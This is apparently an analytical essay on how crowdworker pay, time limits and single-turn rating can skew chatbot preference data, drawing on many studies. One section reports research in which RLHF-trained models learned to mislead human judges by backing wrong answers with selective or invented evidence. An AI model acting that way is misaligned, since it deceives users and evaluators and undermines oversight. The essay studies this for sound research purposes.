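On the other hand, a question is quicker to read. At 240 words a minute, a 20-word question takes five seconds and a 300-word answer takes 75. A rater could read the question, find it sensible and choose it without studying the answer, which saves 70 seconds, worth about 29 cents at $15 an hour. A short reply also gives raters less to object to. But a rater who chooses the long answer without reading it saves the same 70 seconds, so the direction of the error depends on what raters assume about a reply they have only glanced at. Some may assume that a long reply is thorough and others that it is padded.

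### Pay by the task and pay by the minute

The most direct comparison of pay schemes is *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013), which used a planet-finding task. MTurk workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness over about 35 days and drew boxes around any small dips, which a planet causes when it passes in front of the star. The researchers had added simulated dips to real telescope data, so they knew the right answers.

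The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to one of three pay schemes: 3.31 cents per graph, 8 cents per minute, or 1.97 cents per dip marked. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy. After a pilot, they had adjusted the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar. Below, precision is the share of a worker's marks that were real dips, and recall is the share of real dips that the worker marked.

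| Pay | Workers | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 121 | $5.58 | 21.35 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per minute | 117 | $4.80 | 34.65 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Per mark | 118 | $4.80 | 28.02 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph. They were inactive for about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for workers paid by the graph. Excluding inactive time, they still spent about 50% longer on each graph. Their precision was 5.3 percentage points higher and their recall 4.3 points higher. Workers paid by the graph found the smallest share of dips on the hardest graphs.

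So per-item pay can make people work faster and less accurately, at similar hourly earnings. But the per-graph workers made almost the same number of marks as the per-minute workers, because the extra false boxes they drew roughly balanced the extra real dips they missed. This looks more like random error than a bias toward marking too many or too few dips.

The per-mark workers made 41% more marks than the per-minute workers for the same hourly earnings, and their precision was the lowest of the three groups. Mao and colleagues suggest that a worker on this scheme may subconsciously "see" more dips in an ambiguous graph. Pay can evidently bias an uncertain judgement when one response earns more than another. Preference raters normally earn the same for either choice, but a rater who must answer any clarifying question they choose, for no extra pay, is in a position closer to that of the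 per-mark workers.

The size of the effect on speed is less certain than it appears in the table. In the pilot, which had about 70 workers in each group, those on per-minute pay spent only 10% longer on each graph than those on per-graph pay. But per-graph workers earned about $8.06 an hour in the pilot, much more than in the other round, and workers were comparing their pay on internet forums, so the two rounds aren't strictly comparable. The researchers also enforced a minimum of five seconds per graph, which prevented the most extreme rushing.

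Volunteers who had examined the same graphs without pay reached 65.6% precision, about the same as the workers paid per graph, and 51.8% recall, slightly higher than any paid group. They were no more precise than the workers paid by the minute. The volunteers used a somewhat different interface, and some were dedicated amateur astronomers.

Mason and Watts (2009) had earlier studied both the amount and the form of pay on MTurk, with tasks such as ordering images and finding words in jumbled letters. Workers paid more per task completed more tasks, but no more accurately. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes Mason and Watts's proposed explanation, anchoring, in which workers judge what the work is worth by the fee offered, so a higher fee doesn't feel generous.

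Mason and Watts also compared paying workers for each task with paying them only after they finished a whole bundle. Workers put in more effort under the bundle scheme. This doesn't fit well with a simple theory that paying for output makes workers careless, because the bundle scheme also paid for output, and faster workers would have earned more per hour. Effort seems to depend on how workers understand the deal as well as on how much they can earn per hour.

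Outside crowdwork, piece rates have worked where workers face consequences for bad work. Mao and colleagues cite a study of Safelite, a US company that replaces car windscreens, which became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly wages to piece rates. Safelite had a policy that discouraged workers from cutting corners. Poor preference labels are harder to detect than leaking windscreens because they look like any other label.

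### When extra money improves the work

Mason and Watts's finding that higher pay doesn't improve quality does not hold for every task. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 typos they had inserted. After the workers accepted, the researchers told some that they would get another $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found, told others that they would get the extra $1 regardless, and didn't mention a bonus to the rest.

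The performance bonus led workers to find 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus (p = 0.042, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the bonus did nothing). The unconditional $1 also led workers to find 1.3 more typos (p = 0.036). Neither p-value is far below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a second experiment supports the results. When workers had to say whether pairs of pictures were identical, those with a base payment of $1.50 did better than those with 50 cents, and those who could earn a $1 bonus for accuracy did best.

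Ho and colleagues argue that an unconditional payment can improve work because workers think they could still lose it, since anyone who posts a task on MTurk can reject the result and refuse to pay. To test this, they told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it (p = 0.015). Workers have good reason to worry about rejection. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it.

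Ho and colleagues put the worker's choice into a formula:

U(q) = p × Pr(paid | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here q is the quality of the work, p the base payment, b the bonus and c(q) the cost to the worker of producing that quality. The two probabilities are the worker's guesses. Raising p encourages better work only if the worker believes that better work is more likely to get paid. If a preference rater thinks nobody can tell a careful label from a careless one, Pr(paid | q) stays the same however hard they work, and extra care takes effort without raising their expected pay.

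For a bonus to improve the work, extra effort must also improve it. In the proofreading experiment, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found. For transcribing handwriting, Ho and colleagues found no significant link between time and accuracy, and a bonus made no clear difference. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room to improve. A bonus also didn't help workers transcribe heavily accented speech, although they got only 75.4% of the words right. Listening for longer may not help much if someone can't make out a word.

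Differences in task difficulty explain a good part of the disagreement between studies. People do well on easy tasks even when pay is low, and badly on some difficult tasks even when pay is high. Money helps on tasks in between, where people get more right by trying harder. The amount also has to be large enough. In the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while each additional $1 of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found.

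The size of the bonus may account for other weak results. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 financial and social incentives. Only two clearly improved accuracy, by almost half a correct answer over the control group's average of 2.08, according to a summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The accuracy bonuses were just 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a performance bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the base payment and that every group had a bonus, so all the workers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

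Matching the fee to the effort doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked MTurk workers to draw boxes around every face in a photograph. Their standard scheme paid 16 cents for photographs with one to seven faces and 44 cents for those with eight to 14. Average accuracy, measured by how well the boxes fitted on a 100-point scale, was 73.7 under this scheme and 69.1 when the researchers paid a fixed 4 cents per face. It was 59.5 when they promised most of the money as a bonus afterwards, perhaps because workers didn't trust the promise. Under every scheme, accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. One would expect this if workers were economising on time, but tiredness or the difficulty of keeping track of many faces may have mattered more than the fee.

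### What workers and labelling firms report about pay

*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* reports a survey of crowdworkers that received 207 responses, 59 of which the researchers discarded as spam or incomplete. When asked what makes them put in more effort, 73.0% of workers chose bonuses and 49.3% chose higher pay. On average, workers wanted at least $13.72 an hour to take a task. But one worker said extremely high pay causes rushing, because people try to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them.

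Here the worker hurries to get good tasks before a shared supply runs out, which is a different problem from the 90 seconds that cost 37.5 cents. A higher fee makes this competition worse. Giving each rater a reserved set of comparisons would remove the competition but not the per-item incentive. The survey also relies on people's own accounts of what they do, which may flatter them.

*DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) describes workers as wanting to do tasks correctly in as little time as possible, and choosing tasks that let them. If so, per-item pay may affect which comparisons people judge as well as how they judge them. Raters who can skip comparisons may well skip the long or puzzling ones, which could affect the data in much the same way as OpenAI's rule about unclear prompts.

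The labelling firm Mercor makes the same complaint about per-task pay. Its *Incentive Structures* recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project, because workers paid per task take shortcuts, rush through the instructions and choose the easier tasks. Mercor says many of the leading AI labs it works with have adopted hourly pay. It gives no measurements, and it has a financial interest in the advice because it takes a fixed percentage of what the workers earn. It also lists ways to discourage slow work under hourly pay, including a maximum paid time for each task. A rater who keeps thinking past that maximum isn't paid for the extra time, much as under a per-item fee.

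Raters may face other pressures even when the work is paid by the hour. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that a vendor may charge by the hour while running its workforce like a call centre, with productivity quotas. A developer who buys labels at an hourly price therefore can't assume that the raters are free to take their time.

*Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, an article on the labelling firm Pareto's website, says that expert labellers prefer payment per task, despite published research. An expert who works quickly and well would earn more that way, but the preference isn't evidence about the quality of the labels. Rapidata finds annotators through advertisements in consumer apps and gives them no money, which it says reduces their incentive to game the system. They may still rush, since someone who opened an app for another purpose may want to get back to it.

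### From typos and planets to judging replies

Most of these experiments gave workers tasks with correct answers, such as finding typos, so the researchers could measure how much accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference annotation typically has no "true label", because annotators can legitimately want different things. For example, two people may disagree about whether an assistant should have asked a question before answering, even if both judged carefully.

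Andersen and Lau (2018), in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, tested pay on a similar task, in which there was no correct vote. They paid 364 MTurk workers $2, $4, $6 or $8 to read about candidates in a simulated election campaign and then vote. Pay made no systematic difference across dozens of measures of attention, reading time and opinion. The few gaps that appeared formed no pattern. For instance, the $8 group opened the most items of information during the primary, but the $6 group opened the fewest.

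This is mildly reassuring about low pay, but it doesn't settle the question of pay per item. Everyone received a fixed sum for one session, so the experiment compared amounts of pay, not forms of pay. With 70 to 99 people in each group, it could also have missed small effects, and a reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can learn a bias of a few percentage points. Reading about candidates may also be more interesting than comparing hundreds of pairs of replies.

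In the planet experiment, the group paid per item spent less time and made more mistakes. Per-item pay probably affects preference raters in a similar way, because judging replies also seems to improve with effort, as the gain from search tools suggests. It is hard to guess how much accuracy they lose, because a rater may gain little from spending a third minute comparing two short poems but may need ten minutes to check a legal claim.

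It is much harder to infer from these experiments which kind of reply raters' mistakes would favor. Missing a typo is unlike any mistake a rater could make in choosing between a clarifying question and an answer, and none of these experiments tested whether hurried people prefer replies that look finished. The fact-checking argument gives some reason to expect raters to disfavor deferrals and hedges. There is less reason to expect this for clarifying questions, because it would depend on raters treating completeness as a sign of quality or wanting to avoid another turn.

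Paying for accuracy, which worked for typos, is also harder here. A developer can mix in golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers, and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 90 annotators on the crowdwork site Prolific, in which people who passed such questions also labelled other comparisons more accurately. But the questions must have nearly certain answers. If careful people would split evenly over a pair, a rater's choice doesn't reveal whether they thought about it. Many choices between asking and answering are probably close to an even split, so the bonus would depend on the clear cases and give raters little reason to think carefully about the doubtful ones.

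Another way to pay for quality when there is no known answer is to reward agreement. Workers in the experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen did best when their pay depended on predicting what other workers would say. This helps when the truth is the easiest thing for everyone to agree on. For a preference pair, however, it rewards raters for predicting the popular choice. A rater who thinks the clarifying question is better but expects colleagues to choose the immediate answer would earn more by choosing the immediate answer.

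## What do time limits do to the judgement?

Hard cut-offs and target times can both put pressure on raters. A hard cut-off closes the task when time runs out, even if the rater hasn't finished. A target time lets the rater carry on, but running over costs them pay or counts against their record. Raters may also hurry without a time limit, as the workers paid per graph did in the planet-finding experiment.

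A three-minute cut-off mainly affects hard comparisons, which probably include many of those where a clarifying question is the better response. A three-minute target leaves more time for these if the employer averages it over a whole shift instead of applying it to each task. A rater who finishes nine easy comparisons in two minutes each then has 12 minutes for the tenth.

### Timers in the commercial rating of chatbots

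The best-documented case is Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that contractors from firms such as Appen and Accenture audited answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. Some deadlines were as short as three minutes, and some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, said an automated system was flagging workers and "telling us not to take our time". Google disputed this, and said its suppliers set the workers' conditions and Appen handled performance reviews.

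The guidelines, as well as the time limit, discouraged careful checking. They told raters to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a "quick web search", and added that helpfulness ratings did not require a rigorous fact check. A rater who failed to catch a confident but false answer may have been following instructions, and might have done the same with ten more minutes.

Some of Google's raters chose between two chatbot replies, the task that produces preference pairs. They had between 60 seconds and several minutes, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which draws on reporting by Insider. Some said they guessed because they had no time to research which answer was better. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word replies take two and a half minutes to read. If one reply is a 300-word answer and the other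 is a 20-word question, reading both takes 80 seconds, so a rater with 60 seconds could read the question but would have to skim the answer. Google may have kept its shortest time limits for short replies.

Google says the ratings don't directly affect its models' output and that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation, not accuracy. If so, a tilt in their ratings would matter less for training. It could still influence which version of a model looks best to the company.

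GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, supplied Google with raters for Gemini. *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes one worker's testimony, cosigned by seven others, which mentions close to "a thousand tasks a day". Over eight hours, that is about 29 seconds per task. The tasks varied, and many may have been simpler than comparing two replies. GlobalLogic's executives did not respond to the newspaper's interview request.

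The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Some employers give workers an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of the workers who had one felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The share could be lower in the workforce as a whole, because both groups want better conditions for these workers and people with grievances may have been more willing to respond.

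Developers seem to have some say in these targets. According to FES, a German political foundation, the AI company and the labelling firm agree on an average handling time at the start of a project, and AI companies negotiate for a lower figure to get faster results. FES is describing the industry in general, but its account suggests that the labelling firm isn't always solely responsible for the raters' pace.

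Scale AI faces lawsuits over time limits that affect pay. Steve McKinney, who worked for its Outlier division, alleges that the company advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or refused payment for projects that ran over a set time (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). He also alleges that workers had too little time to draft safe responses to questions about self-harm and violence (Bloomberg Law, *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says*, 2024). Chloe Agape, another former worker, sued in May 2025, alleging that Scale AI allotted a set time for each task and paid nothing for work beyond it (Gazetteer SF, *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*). Scale AI responded that its teams work hard to ensure fair pay and that it would "vigorously defend" itself.

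These are allegations, and the coverage doesn't give the number of minutes raters had to compare two replies. If the allegations are accurate, the time allotments work like the maximum paid times that Mercor lists as a way to discourage slow work.

The clearest account of a hard cut-off comes from one worker's blog. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes AI training work that included reviewing generated output. If he went over the expected time, the tool closed the task and gave it to someone else. He says he had to rush, even though he considers himself an efficient computer user.

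Reassigning tasks that exceed the time limit could tilt the labels toward immediate answers even if the limit doesn't change any rater's judgement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 raters would each judge the same pair of replies. Sixty decide within the limit, and 36 of them choose the immediate answer. The other 40 need longer, perhaps because they are checking a claim or thinking about what the user meant, and only 14 of them choose it. With no limit, the raters split evenly. If the tool reassigns each late task until someone finishes in time, all the labels come from fast raters, and the immediate answer gets 60% of them. The limit would have no such effect if fast and slow raters chose the immediate answer at the same rate.

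### Which shortcuts can a hurried rater take?

Jon Krosnick's *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991) introduced the idea of satisficing to survey research. To answer a question properly, a person has to understand it, recall what is relevant, combine this into a judgement and report the result. Krosnick argued that people skimp on these steps when the task is difficult, when they find such thinking hard, or when they aren't motivated. They may do every step less thoroughly, or skip the recall and the judgement. Typical shortcuts include taking the first acceptable option, agreeing with any statement presented, giving every item the same score, choosing at random and answering "don't know".

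Some of these shortcuts have no obvious effect on whether raters choose a clarifying question or an immediate answer. For example, taking the first acceptable reply favours whichever one appears first, and a developer can cancel that out by randomising the order. This shortcut tilts the data toward answers only if raters don't consider a clarifying question acceptable.

A hurried rater might also miss the ambiguity in a request. Someone who asks for "the best way to get to Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. A British rater who reads the request once may think only of the first, and then see directions from London as the right answer and a clarifying question as a delay. But a question like "Do you mean Cambridge in England or in Massachusetts?" reveals the ambiguity to anyone who reads it, which takes about three seconds. Hurried reading should therefore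 lower the ratings of vague questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", more than those of specific ones.

Raters may also take tone as a sign of knowledge, which puts hedged answers at a disadvantage. If a rater has no time to check whether a bridge opened in 1932, "It opened in 1932" sounds better informed than "I think it opened in the early 1930s". *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed replies that were assertive. But a rater with plenty of time can make the same mistake, and a shorter limit makes it more likely only if the rater would have used the extra minutes to check.

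### Experiments with a clock

A time limit can improve judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search topic. They gave some workers a time limit and others none, then compared the labels with expert judgements. Time limits improved the overall quality of the labels, which was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document. One possible reason is that a deadline helps people stay focused.

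That finding should count against assuming that timers simply ruin labels. But a person can often tell whether a document is about the right subject by skimming it, because the evidence is on the page. The value of a clarifying question depends on a conversation that hasn't happened yet, and the value of a hedge depends on facts the rater may have to look up. Thirty seconds could therefore be ample for judging relevance but useless for judging clarifying questions or hedges.

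Wen and colleagues studied a task closer to rating chatbot replies. They hired 35 people through Upwork and gave them three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. Each person saw the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,750 words. Reading that many words at 240 a minute would take about 16 minutes. The researchers also had ten students with programming experience judge whether programs were correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

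Both groups judged output from models before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers used three training signals. The first was a reward model that imitated people's untimed judgements of arguments. The second was a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies to their own prompts. The third, for programming, rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because the students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The last column below covers only cases in which the model was wrong both before and after training.

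| Task and training signal | Time limit | Evaluators' errors before training | Errors after training | Rise in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, untimed human judgements | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but they became much better at convincing people. In the passage task, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

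The time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase in errors. In the first row, the people whose judgements trained the reward model had as much time as they wanted, yet the model that learned from them produced the largest rise in errors. Evidently, even unhurried raters can reward an argument for being persuasive.

The evaluators' time limit may still have made the problem worse. Someone with 20 minutes could read the whole passage and notice a made-up quotation. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a limit, so careful readers could evidently settle these questions. But those groups differed from Wen and colleagues' evaluators in other ways too, such as pooling several opinions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the three-minute limit.

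### When the rater has no settled preference

More time helps only if it lets a rater work out what they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no preference to work out. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because the task requires one. In the classic example, people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random responses. A "constructed preference" is a judgement that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change if other considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from measurement artifacts, such as a misread task, and from genuine preferences, which should stay fairly stable over time and across wordings.

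Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, 136 pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those, the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

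The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification also relies on the researchers' view of which content could support a real preference, and a person might have a reason for liking a greeting less the third time.

In one example of a constructed preference, a user asked whether Kanye was a good role model, and the assistant deferred, saying that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character means looking carefully at what they say and do. The same rater gave this reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it could seem either suitably balanced or evasive. If a rater's score depends on which of these comes to mind first, then anything that reliably brings "evasive" to mind, such as an instruction to reward direct answers, could shift many labels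 in the same direction. A time limit might do that too, but the example doesn't show it.

The second test used PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

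Inconsistent raters' tendency to give lower harm ratings was fairly strong (a correlation of −0.65) and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Someone who sees little harm in a dubious request has less reason to prefer a reply that asks what the request is for, so a similar tendency in preference data could favour immediate answers. This is a guess, since these people rated prompts and never chose between replies. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

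Ghafouri and colleagues did not vary how much time raters had. Their warning about snap judgements appears in a list of ways the method of asking can shape an answer. For that list they cite a 1981 paper by Tversky and Kahneman on how wording affects choices, and Anthropic's 2022 project, neither of which tested time limits on preference labels. Some of their results suggest haste isn't the main cause of the instability. Inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and did well on clear items, and demographic, psychological and behavioural measures barely predicted them. But an attention check that catches someone who isn't reading may well miss someone who reads everything once and moves on.

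### Choosing without an "unsure" option

A time limit harms judgement more if the rater can't leave a comparison undecided. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, reported that GlobalLogic had stopped letting raters skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. The new guidance told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the expertise. They could now skip only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful enough to need special consent. Google said that raters also give useful feedback on style and format.

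For raters with no medical training, rating only those parts has much the same effect as skipping the fact-check. If one reply gives a specific dose and the other recommends asking a pharmacist, they can judge how clear each reply is but not whether the dose is right. Some raters would go by clarity, while others would choose the pharmacist reply because they know they can't judge the dose. Under the new rule, the label depends on which approach is more common. A note about the rater's missing expertise helps only if the developer uses it.

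Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. Many people evidently give an opinion only when they have to. Forcing raters to choose can therefore tilt preference data if those with no opinion all fall back on the same cue. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer a clarifying question, 30 prefer the immediate answer and 40 have no view. If the undecided can say so and the developer drops their responses, the labels split evenly. If they must choose and do so at random, the split stays even. But if 28 of the 40 pick the reply that looks finished, the immediate answer gets 58% of the labels, and the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.32 in its favour.

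Pay may discourage raters from choosing "unsure" even when the option exists. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, a wrong one earned $1, and "unsure" earned $2. A student who guessed would be right half the time, and so could expect $5 by claiming full confidence. The researchers chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A commercial project that paid this way would get few "unsure" answers, even from raters who had doubts.

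There is a case for making raters choose. Krosnick counted "don't know" among the shortcuts, and a rater in a hurry could press "unsure" to avoid the comparisons that need thought. An option meant to let raters express honest doubt would then remove difficult cases from the data, as a skip button can.

### Does less time favour immediate answers?

No published study appears to show that time limits tilt raters toward immediate answers. Maddalena and colleagues varied the time limit, but their workers judged documents rather than answers, and shorter limits improved the labels. In the planet-finding study, workers who spent less time on each graph were less accurate, but they were also paid differently, and their mistakes went in both directions.

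The closest evidence that time limits bias judgement in a particular direction is the 58.5% error rate in Wen and colleagues' passage task. The task had two possible answers, so random errors from haste could not have pushed the error rate above the 50% expected from guessing. The model's arguments were leading evaluators to wrong answers, and three minutes was too little time for most of them to read the passage and resist. An assistant that says it isn't sure offers no such argument, which is a reason to expect raters to favour hedges less under these conditions. But every output in that task argued for an answer, so evaluators had no chance to choose a hedge or a question.

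## Why can a clarifying question lose when only the next reply is judged?

Even a rater with unlimited time sees only the next reply. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) asked several assistants, "Who is the highest paid football player?" Without checking which sport the user meant, GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, and Gemini named the American football quarterback Joe Burrow.

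A rater might compare the Ronaldo answer with the reply "Do you mean soccer or American football?" The rater can assess the names and salaries in the answer right away, but the question becomes useful only after the user names a sport and the assistant replies again.

A rater in London judging a stranger's prompt will probably also take "football" to mean soccer, which makes the Ronaldo answer look correct and the clarifying question pointless. Hiring more raters in London wouldn't help, because they would make the same assumption.

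Anthropic's raters, who wrote their own requests, did see where a chosen question led, but only after they had recorded their choice.

Raters who see only the next reply can also overrate a clarifying question when the question is sensible but the assistant would have botched the answer that followed.

### When is a question worth the extra turn?

Suppose 60 of every 100 people who ask about the highest-paid football player mean soccer and 40 mean American football. An immediate answer about soccer satisfies 60 of them. If the assistant first asks which sport they mean and then answers correctly 90% of the time, it satisfies 90, but all 100 need an extra turn.

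Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, and the inconvenience of an extra turn subtracts c. The immediate answer is then worth 0.6 on average and asking is worth 0.9 − c, so asking is better when c is below 0.3. For typing "soccer", c is probably much smaller than that.

Raters who judge only the next reply don't see this gain. If they all assume the user means soccer, the immediate answer appears to satisfy everyone, while the clarifying question hasn't yet given anyone an answer.

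M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general rule, which comes from decision theory:

value of asking = expected value of the best reply after hearing the user's answer − expected value of the best reply now

The assistant should ask a question when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of an extra turn. So a question has no value if no possible answer would change what the assistant does, however unsure the assistant is. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what kind of wood the table is made of, but the answer matters much more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

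The threshold of 0.3 depends on the assistant using the user's answer well. If it were right only 65% of the time after asking, asking would be better only if the penalty for the extra turn were below 0.05. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn question answering, so the assumed 90% may be too high.

Clarifying questions are more valuable when a wrong guess does more harm. Suppose the probabilities stay the same for the user who says "clean up my desktop", but a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a right one does good. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 − (0.4 × 2) = −0.2. Asking first is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 2) − c = 0.7 − c, so it is better whenever c is below 0.9.

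Questions are less valuable when users can easily correct a wrong guess. Someone who wanted Joe Burrow and got Ronaldo can reply, "No, American football." Suppose reading and correcting the wrong answer subtracts d from the value of the exchange, and the second answer is right 90% of the time. Answering first is now worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.9 − d), or 0.96 − 0.4d. If d is 0.25, this is 0.86, and asking is better only when c is below 0.04. So for many everyday requests, raters who prefer an immediate answer may well be right, even if they never thought about the next turn.

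### Judging after one more exchange

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose double-turn judging, in which the raters themselves answer each clarifying question. Several people judge each request, and the developer keeps all their interpretations instead of reducing them to a majority view.

One study tested this with simulated users. It used real Google searches for which human annotators had supplied answers, and treated each distinct answer as the one a particular user expected. A language model played that user and replied to each clarifying question, the assistant answered again, and a program checked the result. A question's score was the share of simulated users who ended up with the answer they expected, while an immediate answer's score was the share whose expected answer it matched.

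Ties went to the immediate answer, to discourage needless questions. Suppose three of five simulated users mean soccer and two mean American football. The Ronaldo answer is right for three of the five. A question wins if it leads to correct answers for all five, but loses if the assistant then gets two of them wrong, because that is a tie. This rule penalizes the extra turn only slightly, since a question that helps just one more user in five still wins, even if it annoys the other four.

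The procedure averages outcomes across users, and counting their votes instead could give a different result. If a developer showed 100 real users both exchanges and asked them to vote, the 60 who meant soccer would choose the immediate answer, which gave them what they wanted without an extra turn. Of the other 40, 36 would get a correct answer only through the question and vote for the question, and four would get a wrong answer either way. The immediate answer would get at least 60% of the votes, even though it would satisfy only 60 users, compared with 90 for the question.

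A vote counts the same whether the preferred reply saves the user ten seconds or leads to a useful answer they would otherwise not get. A standard reward model learns from the share of votes, so showing raters the next turn would not by itself make the model favour the question here. Showing it would still be better than using single-turn labels, which could favour the immediate answer 100 to 0 if every rater assumed the user meant soccer. If the test is what informed users would choose for themselves, a 60% share for the immediate answer isn't a tilt.

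### How much did outcome labels help?

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small language models and tested them on 1,960 questions, with GPT-4 simulating the users. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of expected answers it finds.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
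| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model scored each question based on the conversation so far. Training on its rankings helped Llama 2, helped Gemma slightly and hurt Llama 3 slightly. Training on outcomes helped all three, and beat training on the reward model's rankings by 4.4 to 5.6 points.

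The comparison is somewhat unfair to immediate answers. A simulated user couldn't correct an answer about the wrong sport, whereas a clarifying question always gave the assistant a second reply. As the football example shows, an easy correction can remove most of the advantage of asking.

For Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, the gains were larger on questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous, so they don't come mainly from resolving ambiguity. With Llama 2, ranking by outcome instead of by reward model added 7.3 points on those questions and 2.5 on ambiguous ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear.

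The simulated user may be part of the reason, because it is given the expected answer and can hint at it. If an assistant is unsure who wrote a song and asks whether the user means the main composer or a co-writer, the simulated user's reply can help rule out wrong names. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints could remain. A real user who asks who wrote a song generally doesn't know, so they can't give such hints.

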